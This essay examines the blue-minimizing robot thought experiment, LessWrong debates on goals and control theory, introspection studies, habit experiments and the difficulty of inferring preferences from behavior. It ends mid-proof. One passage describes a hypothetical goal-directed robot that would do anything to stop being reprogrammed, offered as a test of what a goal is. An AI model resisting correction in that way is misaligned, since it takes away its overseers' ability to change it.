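# The Blue-Minimizing Robot: whether a system that only executes behaviors has goals

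## The robot, its program and the argument that it has no goal

The blue-minimizing robot is a thought experiment about what it takes for a system to have a goal. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, introduced it in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), a post he wrote under the name Yvain on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post describes a machine that fires a laser at blue things. Alexander claims that the machine is not trying to rid the world of blue, although it appears to be. The post was the first in a series, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists sixteen entries, on subjects from animal learning to self-deception and the limits of introspection. In the series, Alexander argued that humans are a good deal like the robot.

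The argument contrasts two kinds of system. A behavior-executor carries out fixed responses to inputs without choosing them for their results. A utility maximizer chooses the action it expects to lead to the highest utility. Its utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A goal, in Alexander's sense, is an outcome that a system keeps working toward by different means as circumstances change. Alexander did not spell out this definition in the post. It emerged in the comments, in an argument with a reader who used "goal" more loosely, and this difference greatly affected their exchange.

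### The program

The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its program is a short loop:

1. Move forward a set distance.
2. Sweep the camera across the scene.
3. Average the red, green and blue values of the pixels in the image, and compare the blue value with a threshold.
4. If the blue value passes the threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the world that matches the blue area of the image.
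5. Continue on its way.

The program contains nothing else, so it doesn't count blue objects or check whether a shot worked. Anyone watching the robot would still call it a blue-minimizer, and Alexander offers two backstories that would make the name natural. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells carrying a blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

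The robot's name is slightly inaccurate even when nobody is trying to fool it. One commenter pointed out that white, fuchsia and teal all have a high blue component, so a robot that checks only the blue value will shoot at white things too. An engineer could fix this by comparing blue with red and green, and Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the flaw. But the flaw shows that the rule applies to a number from a camera, which only sometimes tracks the color of an object.

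### Changing the surroundings

Suppose the robot enters a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object five meters in front of itself. The robot does nothing when its camera passes over the projector. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires, and the beam goes straight through. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue image, but the robot never does this, however many times it enters the room.

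A single shot at the hologram would prove little, because a person hunting blue objects who had never seen a hologram would probably shoot at it too. Alexander therefore adds a side module, a human-level intelligence inside the robot that cannot read the source code and learns about the robot only by watching what it does. The module concludes, like everyone else, that the robot is a blue-minimizer. Someone then teaches the module exactly what a hologram projector is and how it works, but when the robot goes back into the room, it shoots the hologram again.

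The color-inverting lens changes the robot's input and leaves the room as it is. Suppose color values run from 0 to 255, the blue value is b, and the threshold is t. The robot fires its laser when b > t. A lens that turns every value into its opposite makes the camera read 255 − b, so the same program now makes the robot fire when 255 − b > t, or b < 255 − t. It now shoots yellow things, which have almost no blue in them, and does not shoot blue ones. The robot does not stop anyone from fitting the lens, except by firing at them if they are wearing blue. Nor does it correct for the lens by aiming at whatever now looks yellow.

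A commenter added a third case, a blue-tinted mirror. The mirror registers as blue, the robot fires at it, and the robot shoots itself.

| Situation | What a true blue-minimizer would do | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blue object | Destroy it | Fires at it and destroys it |
| Gray projector, blue hologram | Destroy the projector once it understood the trick | Fires at the hologram on every visit |
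| Color-inverting lens | Resist the lens, remove it, or aim at what looks yellow | Fires at yellow things and spares blue ones |
| Blue-tinted mirror | Avoid wrecking the laser it needs for other blue things | Fires and hits itself |
| Side module that understands all of this | Use the knowledge to pick a better method | Fires exactly as before |

The first row is the only one in which the columns agree, and it happens to be the situation the designers had in mind.

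The module can see that it is shooting yellow objects. Alexander imagines it horrified and ashamed, wondering why it can no longer summon the will to destroy blue ones. It seeks advice and gets three answers, which affectionately parody the ways LessWrong readers explained human inconsistency. A LessWrong user named after a Harry Potter villain says that robots care only about status and merely pretend to care about blue. The economist Robin Hanson says that the robot contains several agents, one opposed to blue and another to yellow, who might strike a bargain. Anna Salamon, who wrote on the site about why people fail to pursue their own aims, recommends special techniques for staying focused. Alexander grants that each is partly right, but all three assume that the robot has strayed from a goal.

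Several readers thought it was unfair to add the side module. One asked whether the robot just had two programs that never interact, one for shooting and one for thinking. Another, endoself, asked why the intelligent part should care about blue. If someone replaced endoself's motor cortex with the robot's code, endoself would conclude "that I had lost control of my motor cortex" rather than discover a new passion for destroying blue things. A third reader observed that the label "blue-minimizer" is attractive only while the module can't communicate. If the module had a speaker and shouted warnings at people in blue shirts, the label would no longer cover the robot's behavior.

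These objections are right about the module. Its knowledge never reaches the part of the robot that fires, so it fails to change anything because of how Alexander designed the robot. When a reader asked whether the module could control the robot, Alexander replied that the setup was a metaphor for people, which is a separate claim with its own evidence. But the argument that the robot has no goal doesn't depend on the module. Without the module, the robot runs a loop that has no place to put a fact about projectors, even if someone supplied one.

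### Overfitting and the confusion of levels

Alexander considers the natural reply that the robot does have a utility function, which might be more complicated than minimizing blue. He calls one candidate, roughly "minimize whatever your current visual system represents as blue, except for holograms", overfitting. In statistics, a curve wiggly enough to pass through every data point is usually worthless for predicting the next one, because it fits the data without capturing a pattern. The robot's supposed utility function has the same problem, since every clause was added as an exception after somebody saw the robot do something a blue-minimizer would not do.

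The comments contain a nice example of this happening in real time. One reader suggested that the robot has, at most, a preference for seeing blue and shooting over seeing blue and not shooting. Another brought up the mirror: the robot will shoot itself, and so lose most of its future chances to shoot. A reply rescued the preference by noting that a wrecked robot will not see any more blue either, so it will not end up seeing blue without shooting. What if the camera is indestructible and the laser is not? Then the robot will destroy its own laser and go on seeing blue, unable to shoot. So perhaps what it prefers is *trying* to shoot. But it would fire just as readily if the reflected beam were going to damage its program, so that it would no longer even try. At this point the reader who had been defending the preference gave up and agreed that goals were the wrong way to describe the thing.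 (With enough ingenuity some utility function will fit any behavior at all. Alexander's complaint is that such a fit explains nothing.)

One commenter argued that "a fairly stupid blue minimizer" is still a good scientific model of the robot because it is short, easy to use, and right most of the time. It works because the designers wanted blue things destroyed and did the best they could within their budget, so the robot behaves like a dim creature with the designers' aim. This seems correct, and it explains why the description comes to mind so easily. But it supports the description only as a rule of thumb for predicting the robot in situations where its makers expected to use it, and Alexander's examples all fall outside those situations.

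The other half of Alexander's conclusion is that the robot's designers did have a goal. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to stop terrorists in blue uniforms. Because it expected those terrorists to have no hologram projectors or inverting lenses, the programmers could safely replace that goal with a rule about pixel values. They put only the rule into the robot, and the goal remained their own. Saying that the robot has the goal of minimizing blue is therefore what Alexander calls "a confusion of levels", because it treats the reason for writing the code as something the code contains. Letter openers exist because people want to open letters, but nobody thinks that a letter opener wants to open them. People make this mistake more easily with the robot because it moves around and picks targets.

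### The test behind the argument

In the comments, Alexander explained what having a goal would require by describing a second machine, Robot-1, which has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tries to reprogram Robot-1 to build automobiles, it will do anything it can to stop him, because a Robot-1 that builds automobiles leaves more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot would let the hacker reprogram it, and it would not take the lens off even if it had an arm. Alexander added that it cannot even have the goal of following its own program, since it would do nothing to stop someone from changing that program.

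The test for a goal is to change the context and see whether the system still steers toward the same outcome. Another reader said that in goal-driven behavior, the means vary with circumstances while the end stays roughly fixed, and the system often prepares its means before it needs them. The blue robot, by contrast, always uses the same means, and the result depends on its surroundings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, seems to have reached the same conclusion in his comment on the post. He wrote that the robot is not a consequentialist, meaning that it has no model of the world with which to predict the results of its choices. It does not steer the universe toward any particular outcome across different contexts, because it "explicitly doesn't contain a future-steering engine."

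Yudkowsky's comment joins two ideas: that a system reaches the same outcome in altered conditions, and that it predicts results and chooses by them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to the site, described a robot that does the second without the first. Dai's robot models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn some other color, and chooses its actions using a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. By stipulation, it behaves just like Alexander's robot. It shoots holograms forever because it always predicts that the next shot will work. One reply was that such a robot is a consequentialist about its grid and not about our world, which seems right. A planning engine can therefore pass Alexander's test only if it is connected to the actual world well enough to detect when a method has stopped working.

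### Kennaway's objection

Richard Kennaway, who had written introductory posts on control theory for LessWrong, made the most probing criticism. (Alexander replied that those posts had helped the idea of the robot to click.) Kennaway wrote that saying the robot has no goal because it merely runs a program is exactly like saying it has no goal because it is made of atoms. Some explanations do show that the thing they explain doesn't exist. Nobody who understands mines still believes in kobolds, the spirits that miners once blamed for trouble underground. But rainbows still exist even though physics explains them. Kennaway thought goals were like rainbows, and that control theory had already explained them.

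On this account, a goal belongs to a control system, a device that acts to hold some quantity near a set value. Richard Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, defines the controlled variable as the one that the system keeps in a goal or reference state, protected from disturbances. His example is Romeo controlling his distance from Juliet, which depends on where both of them are. Kennaway described the robot in the same terms. The controlled variable is the number of blue objects, n, and the reference value is zero, so the error is n. When the error is positive, the robot fires, which reduces n in the environment its builders had in mind. Its goal is to keep the error at zero. The robot is not aware of this goal, and it has no further goal of being the best possible destroyer of blue objects. Homeland Security also has a real goal, but it is a different one, located outside the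 robot, and the robot still has its own.

Holograms are consistent with this account. They are blue objects that lasers cannot damage, and a robot surrounded by them is a control system facing disturbances too strong for it to counteract. Kennaway said that asking whether it is *still* a control system is like asking whether a table is still a table when one leg has come off.

Alexander was puzzled because the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. It looks like plain stimulus and response, in which the robot sees blue and fires its laser. Kennaway answered that a thermostat taken off the wall is also pure stimulus and response. Warming its sensor flips a switch, and cooling the sensor flips it back. In a room with a heater, the same device holds the temperature steady. The experimenter can no longer set the sensor's temperature at will, because the thermostat counteracts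 every attempt. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the sensor's temperature stays the same while the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who did not know about the thermostat would have to conclude that candles cool rooms. On this view, a device is a control system because of the loop that runs out through its surroundings and back to its sensor, so the goal can't be found by examining the program alone.

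This is a good answer to the complaint about the missing variable, but it is less clear that the robot has much of a loop. Even a commenter sympathetic to control theory had doubts, because Alexander had specified a program that scans and shoots rather than one that detects too much blue and removes it. The program's fifth step supports this doubt. The robot fires and moves on, and it shoots at a surviving blue object only if a later sweep happens to detect it, whereas a thermostat leaves the heater running until the reading returns to the set point. The robot's behavior probably still counts as weak control.

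The candle example also counts slightly against Kennaway. A thermostat with a candle beside it lets the room go cold, and a robot with a lens over its camera leaves blue objects intact. Both devices regulate a reading, so they fail to control what people care about when someone interferes with that reading. DigiVis' *Reflections on Cybernetics*, an annotated online text, distinguishes the user from the thermostat much as Alexander would. The user desires a certain temperature, while the thermostat "knows nothing of the room or of desirable temperatures" and only removes a discrepancy between two values.

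If the controlled quantity is the reading, perhaps the robot's goal is to minimize its *perception* of blue. The doubting commenter guessed that Kennaway would say this. Alexander replied that a robot with that goal, in his sense of the word, would fire once, at its own camera, and then sit still until someone turned it off. The commenter answered that systems need not pursue their goals efficiently, and that goals are in the eye of the beholder. On this view the robot can still be said to have a goal, but if having a goal does not make a system more likely to take an obvious route to it, an observer who knows the goal can predict very little about what the system will do next.

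Alexander conceded that the robot has goals under Kennaway's definition, in which case he would restate his thesis to say that those goals are "not context-independent and reflective". Kennaway did not object to the restated version. He had already said that the robot cannot think about its goal or consider whether its approach is right, and he now added that it contains no representation of any part of itself and does not look for other ways to succeed. By the end, they would have given the same answers in every row of the table above.

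Much of this dispute is about the word "goal". Kennaway uses it broadly enough that thermostats have goals, while Alexander uses it in a stricter sense that excludes the robot. Kennaway was right that the robot cannot lack a goal merely because it "does exactly what it says in its program". Robot-1 also does exactly what its program says, and Alexander accepted that real goals reduce to some programs. Alexander's argument therefore has to rest entirely on the change of context. It can, because the two senses of the word lead to different expectations there. Someone who believes the robot has a goal in the strict sense will wrongly expect it to go for the projector, while someone who believes it has a goal only in Kennaway's sense will correctly expect blue objects to become scarcer in ordinary surroundings.

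Kennaway and Alexander still disagreed about which sense of "goal" deserves study. Kennaway thought Alexander's notion "too large and fuzzy" and wanted a science of living things to begin with loops that researchers can measure under normal conditions. He distrusted conclusions drawn from systems under extreme stress, and pointed out that laboratory rats typically enter behavioral experiments weighing a fifth less than normal. Alexander wanted the notion people use when they worry about what an AI with a goal might do, and for that purpose the strange conditions are the ones that matter.

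## Whether humans are behavior-executors

Alexander called the robot a metaphor for people because he thought much of what they call their preferences is really a set of tendencies, though he did not say that people have no goals at all. By a tendency he meant a disposition to act a certain way in a certain situation, without implying a stable preference behind it. He thought conscious ambitions behave somewhat like real preferences and cravings do not.

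### Cookies, astronauts and burning buildings

Alexander imagines being on a diet and tempted by a cookie in front of him. If the cookie were gone and he had a red button that would teleport one from the store into his stomach, he expects he would feel no urge to press it. He would not hesitate to press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies, even though he would then eat fewer of them. If somebody distracted him and took the cookie, he would not be upset later about missing it. The urge is therefore a response to a cookie in view rather than something that steers him toward a world in which he eats more cookies, much as the robot's shot is a response to blue in the camera.

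A boy who wants to be an astronaut gives the opposite answers. He would press a button that made him an astronaut, but he would avoid one that removed the wish, because without the wish he would never become an astronaut. He would be angry if a distraction made him miss the application deadline. Psychiatrists call a wish that the person endorses, like the boy's, ego syntonic, and an unwelcome craving ego dystonic.

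Anger is the weakest of these tests. One commenter pointed out that a machine built only to make paperclips would have a completely clear goal, yet it would not get angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories. Anger is probably a signal to other people. The green button is a better test, but addicts complicate it. If a craving is only an urge that they would gladly lose, it is puzzling that they find it so hard to check into rehab. Another commenter answered that rehab means a long, unpleasant stretch without the drug, and probably a loss of status, before any benefit arrives. That seems right, so refusing rehab is not the same as refusing the button. It also shows that people rarely get the chance to remove a desire without other consequences.

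Alexander makes a similar argument about the fear of death in *Secrets of the eliminati*, another post in the series. Advocates of cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, sometimes argue that anyone who would run from a burning building must strongly dislike death, and so contradicts their own preferences if they decline cryonics and call death a natural part of life. Alexander reverses the argument by asking why someone who hasn't signed up for cryonics, and so evidently doesn't fear death much, would run from the fire. Both versions assume that a person has one fixed attitude to death and consults it for every decision. Alexander thinks there are only two tendencies: a burning building makes people flee, and the thought of dying of old age doesn't make them buy cryonics. People watch themselves do these things, guess at their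 opinion of death, and perhaps change some of their behavior to match the guess.

A commenter proposed instead that people have preferences to live, to conform and to procrastinate, all at the same time. In the fire, the preference for living acts more or less alone, while in the case of cryonics the other two work against it. This account explains the same behavior and still holds that people have preferences. The two accounts would make different predictions if cryonics became ordinary and took no effort to arrange. The commenter should then expect many people to sign up, while Alexander would have no particular reason to expect that. Alexander offers no evidence that would settle which account is right.

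Alexander places his view within a philosophical dispute about the mind. Reductionists hope to reduce goals and preferences to smaller parts, such as the appropriate neurons. Eliminativists hold that people, like the robot, have no goals or preferences until an observer starts generalizing about their behavior. He illustrates the eliminativist view with a person who eats dinner at six every day. On this view, it is fair to summarize the pattern as a preference for eating at six, but the preference does not explain why the person ate at six on Tuesday.

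### Guessing at one's own motives

Nobody has ever pressed the buttons in the button tests. Alexander only asked himself what he would do, which is awkward because he next argues that people are bad at knowing why they do things. His evidence, in *The limits of introspection*, comes almost entirely from a review by two psychologists, Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* proposed that people who explain their own behavior do not observe its causes. They pick a cause that seems plausible, and are right when it happens to be the real one.

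One of their examples is a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter. Subjects took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. The experimenters first gave some of them a placebo and said it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are the symptoms people usually report from the shocks themselves. Subjects who could blame the pill for these symptoms took four times as much current as the others. When an interviewer asked why they had taken so much, a typical subject said he had built radios as a boy and had maybe got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The rest typically found the hypothesis interesting and thought it probably applied to other people.

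In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. He asked subjects to tie the ends together, and each time they succeeded he told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the last solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and subjects typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When asked where the idea came from, subjects said that it had just dawned on them, and one subject, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some subjects a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint.

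Nisbett and Wilson found the clothing effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with smells. They asked 378 passersby to pick the best of four nightgowns and 52 to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. People favored whatever was on the right, and with the stockings they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. The four pairs were identical, so quality could not have guided the choice. No shopper mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when an interviewer suggested it.

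A LessWrong reader who looked for the original data found that Nisbett and Schachter's 1966 article on the shock study does not mention what the subjects thought about the pill. The figure of 3 in 12 comes from unpublished interviews that Nisbett and Wilson described briefly eleven years later. The reader wondered whether the pill had affected only the three people who noticed it, in which case everyone's account of himself was correct. If the fourfold figure compares averages, and the other nine subjects behaved like the comparison group, then the three must have averaged about thirteen times the usual current, since (12 × 4 − 9) ÷ 3 = 13. This can't be ruled out, because people differ enormously in how they respond to shocks. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) had 74 students choose a level that was unpleasant but not painful, and the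 choices ran from 0.6 to 60 milliamps.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies is less open to this objection. They had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked questions such as the name of a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the average rate of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. For each pair, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who were actually influenced. If the reports were accurate, this ratio would be near 100%, but it ranged from 0 to 244%. The ratios must be noisy because each pair influenced so few students, but they give little sign that the students knew what had influenced them. Alexander adds that when outsiders guessed which words would change which answers, their guesses were similar to the students' reports and unrelated to the real effects.

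Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also conceded that shoppers might have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people are never right about their own thinking.

The record is mixed, although Alexander told a reader that, as far as he knew, later research had confirmed the same points. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but said that no empirical research program was continuing its work. Critics objected that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests, and a reanalysis of a related study found evidence that its subjects did have access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What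 We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stockings experiment, argues that researchers have confused a decision with its causes. On this view, a shopper might introspect accurately on the process of deciding and still not know what caused it.

In the best modern test, people understood their own choices much better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other participants saw all of a person's choices and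 earned money for guessing the weights accurately, but they did worse than the person who had made the choices. This contradicts the idea that people know themselves only as an outsider would. It is weaker evidence that the shoppers understood their choices, because Morris and colleagues displayed every attribute and told people at the start to notice how they were choosing, whereas nobody tells shoppers to notice whether an item is at the right-hand end of the table.

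Researchers are having a similar argument about language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could detect and name a concept inserted into their internal activity on about 20% of trials under the best settings. A critic, Sridharan, found that open models were on average just as likely to answer yes about a concept that nobody had inserted. As of August 2026, none of the machine experiments collected under LessWrong's introspection tag had compared a model's reports with an outside observer's guesses.

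Even if Nisbett and Wilson were right about everything, people could still differ from the robot, because someone can pursue a goal without knowing what prompted each step. Maier's subjects could not say where the idea of the pendulum came from, but they kept trying different methods to reach the same result, which the robot cannot do. The stocking study is better evidence for Alexander, since the shoppers seem to have responded to position in a way that served no aim they would recognize.

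### Making the reward worthless

One commenter suggested that the person who eats at six does so to sleep better. If so, that person would change the hour if early dinners stopped helping, whereas someone for whom six o'clock merely triggers eating would still eat then. Psychologists run this kind of test, called outcome devaluation, and it is about as close as an experiment can come to repeating the robot's encounter with the hologram.

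Adams and Dickinson developed the method with rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets worthless to it, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. They return the rat to the lever but give it no pellets, so it can't learn anything new during the test. If it presses less, it must be using what it knows about the lever together with what it now wants. De Wit and colleagues recount that rats pressed less after moderate training but went on pressing after extensive training. So a rat can start with something like a goal and, through repetition alone, become a behavior-executor with respect to that lever.

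If people worked the same way, long practice should make them robotic too. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practiced for three days kept pressing keys for a snack they were sick of, while those who had practiced for one day cut back. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, with 304 people in all, and failed each time.

| What people learned to do | People | Training compared | How the reward lost its value |
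|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
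| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

More training did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the disconnected side by 74% on average and to the live side by 2%. De Wit and colleagues warned against reading too much into null results. Some people did keep responding for worthless rewards, especially in the snack experiments, and a few days of training may be too short to form a habit. They cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, and as many as 254.

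Most later work has also failed to show that extra training makes people's responses habitual. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, report that two more teams could not reproduce Tricomi's result. In both studies, most participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack regardless of how much they had trained, and the teams concluded that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubted this because participants didn't have to eat their winnings immediately, and a person who is full may still want M&Ms for later. They repeated the experiment on 107 students with money instead of food, and told them on the screen that gold, previously a prize, would now reduce their earnings. Extra training again made no difference. Most students adjusted their responses, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood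 the announcement. Another standard test for habits changes the rule so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this test didn't detect habit formation either.

Habits do appear in people under other conditions. People forced to respond very quickly in experiments make habitual errors that they avoid when they have longer to prepare. And in a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate stale popcorn in a cinema but not in a meeting room. The urge came from the place and not from any desire for popcorn, much as in Alexander's cookie example. The evidence as a whole suggests that people have many fixed responses of this kind and can usually override them when they have time and a reason.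 It doesn't support the stronger claim that people are only behavior-executors, though experiments lasting a few days are a poor guide to habits that someone has repeated every evening for twenty years.

### Whether a preference has to be one thing in the brain

Several of Alexander's readers thought he was using the wrong standard for what counts as a preference. The robot's program has no line for its supposed goal, and he suspected that the brain has no single item for a preference either. One commenter pointed out that a pixel in a JPEG can be red even though no single bit in the file makes it red. The information is spread across the file, in bits that also have other functions. A preference might be spread across the brain in the same way.

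This is a good objection to any argument from "no single item" to "no preference", but it does not answer the argument from the cookie, which concerns what people do when circumstances change. Another reader said that modeling other people as having preferences usually works, so to be convincing, an eliminativist should produce a different model that predicts them better. Alexander did not have one. He admitted to being less sure of his grasp of eliminativism than of evolutionary psychology, and he defended it mainly as a way of ruling out bad ideas, such as the idea that a skeptic who runs from a creaky staircase at midnight has a single value for belief in ghosts. A third reader found the approach self-defeating, since trying to learn the truth about the robot is itself a goal.

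The side module is a weaker part of the analogy. Teaching the module about hologram projectors doesn't change what the robot does. But when de Wit and colleagues told people that one wrist was now safe, most of them stopped pressing the pedal for that wrist, and a sentence about gold had the same effect on most of the Spanish students. People's understanding clearly affects what they do, though not always fully, as the skeptic on the staircase shows. Alexander allowed that conscious approval can motivate behavior to a small degree, but the experiments suggest that the effect is larger, at least for simple actions with clear consequences.

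### Bob's jail sentences

In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Alexander tries to save part of the idea of preferences. Someone asks Bob for a fair punishment for a homeless man who steals $1,000, and Bob says ten years in prison. Later, when he has forgotten the question, he says five years for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. Both answers are stable, since he repeats them whenever he has forgotten the earlier ones. When he sees them side by side, he could say that poor people deserve harsher sentences, but more likely he says that he must have been prejudiced and changes the numbers so that the larger theft gets the longer sentence.

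An equation could probably reproduce Bob's original answers, with terms for the thief's wealth, the sum stolen, how recently Bob has eaten and whether his local team has been winning. Alexander won't call this equation a preference, because Bob would be horrified to see it and would have surgeons remove it from his brain if he could, which is equivalent to pressing the green button. It is more accurate to say that Bob has a tendency to answer one way about the homeless man, another way about the manager, and further tendencies toward fairness, compassion and consistency. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting these tendencies against one another until they fit together and the person endorses the result. Alexander considers a tendency that survives this process the closest thing to a preference that anyone has.

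Some readers defended Bob. One pictured the homeless man pointing a gun at a cashier and the manager sitting at a spreadsheet. If Bob pictured the same thing, his sentences may reflect a view about violence that he would still hold after thinking it over. Another reader imagined slapping himself by reflex whenever he saw red, disapproving of it, and being unable to stop. He presumably does not prefer to be slapped, which would mean that a settled tendency is not enough for a preference and that his endorsement matters more. Alexander replied that he had chosen the word "tendency" mainly to avoid implying beliefs, because he was unsure about them.

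The usual argument for consistency is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone with inconsistent beliefs. Someone who gives a coin a two-thirds chance of heads and also a two-thirds chance of tails should be willing to risk $2 to win $1 on each. One bet will win $1 and the other will lose $2, so this person loses a dollar however the coin lands. But Alexander notes that a person who declines to bet loses nothing, and that people often decline. He treats consistency as one more tendency, which most people happen to endorse strongly, and is not convinced that it should always override the others.

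Consistency also doesn't determine which man's sentence Bob should change. He could raise the manager's to twelve years and leave the homeless man's at ten, or leave the manager's at five and cut the homeless man's to one. Either change removes the contradiction, and Bob might endorse whichever he thought of first.

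## Whether preferences can be inferred from behavior

In August 2011, a few weeks after the first robot post, another LessWrong writer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked how people could tell an AI what kind of world they want if they have no stable desires for it to learn. He worried that they might not, partly because of a 1981 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people programs against a disease. 72% chose a program when told it would save 200 people, but only 22% chose a numerically identical program when told that 400 people would die. His other reason was that the eye measures light relative to the surroundings, which is why blue jeans look the same indoors and in sunlight a million times brighter. Muehlhauser concluded that the brain can't directly value the absolute strength of a stimulus.

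The second reason is weak because, as one commenter pointed out, people can care whether they have $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, although no nerve connects them to the bank. The experiment is more troubling because an AI that watched both groups would see them make opposite choices about the same number of lives. It could conclude either that people like cheerful descriptions or that they care about lives and the wording misled them.

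Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn what people want, so that nobody has to write it down as a formula. The usual way to learn it from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its actions. A policy is the complete rule for what a system does in each situation. A reward function represents the agent's goals by scoring states or actions. A planner is the assumed procedure, including any biases and errors, that turns the reward function into the policy. In Muehlhauser's example, a taste for cheerful descriptions would belong to the reward function, while being misled by them would belong to the planner. The observer sees only the policy and has to guess the reward function and the planner.

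### A reward for doing whatever one does

Every policy maximizes some reward function. Write π(s) for the action that a policy takes in state s, and define the reward for taking action a in state s as

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy could earn more. This method works for any behavior, because the observer writes down the behavior first and then awards points for it. It is an extreme case of the overfitting that Alexander complained about.

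Any behavior can be described as maximizing some reward if the reward can score actions, but the description is empty when the reward can be for performing the very actions in question. If the reward depended only on how many blue things exist, and did not rank all outcomes equally, it would not lead a rational, well-informed planner to destroy ordinary blue objects and then keep firing at a hologram while the projector sat nearby.

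### Three explanations of one robot

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty gets worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Their argument is easiest to follow on a robot with two possible inputs, blue and not blue, and two possible actions, shooting and moving on. Its policy is to shoot when it sees blue and to move on otherwise. Here are three explanations of that policy:

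| Planner | Reward on seeing blue | Reward on seeing no blue | How the planner chooses | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Shoot 1, move on 0 | Shoot 0, move on 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Shoots blue, passes everything else |
| Indifferent | Shoot 0, move on 0 | Shoot 0, move on 0 | Ignores the reward and follows the program | Shoots blue, passes everything else |
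| Perverse | Shoot −1, move on 0 | Shoot 0, move on −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Shoots blue, passes everything else |

The first robot always achieves its goals. The second is Alexander's robot, which only executes behaviors. The third always does what is worst by its own preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward. The blue-minimizing robot's behavior is therefore compatible even with a reward function for protecting blue objects, if its planner is bad enough at maximizing reward.

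More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Adding a hologram to the robot's inputs adds a row to the policy, and all three explanations fit that row too. Alexander's test of changing the context reveals more of a policy, but it doesn't determine how to divide that policy between a reward and a planner.

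An AI that guesses a person's preferences wrongly could serve them badly. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the most any policy could get. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half the worst possible for some reward function. Suppose the AI chooses once between two actions, with rewards from −1 to 1. If it picks one, that action may be worth −1 and the other 1, which gives the worst possible regret of 2. Flipping a coin limits its expected regret to 1, and it cannot guarantee anything better. Since every reward function is compatible with the person's behavior, watching them for longer won't rule out the bad case.

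### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often face several explanations of the same data, and they normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. Write K for this length, and let (p, R) be any planner and reward that together produce the policy π. The argument has two steps:

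1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, which takes only a short extra instruction. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. Short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three explanations in the table. So the complexity of each is at most K(π) plus another small constant.

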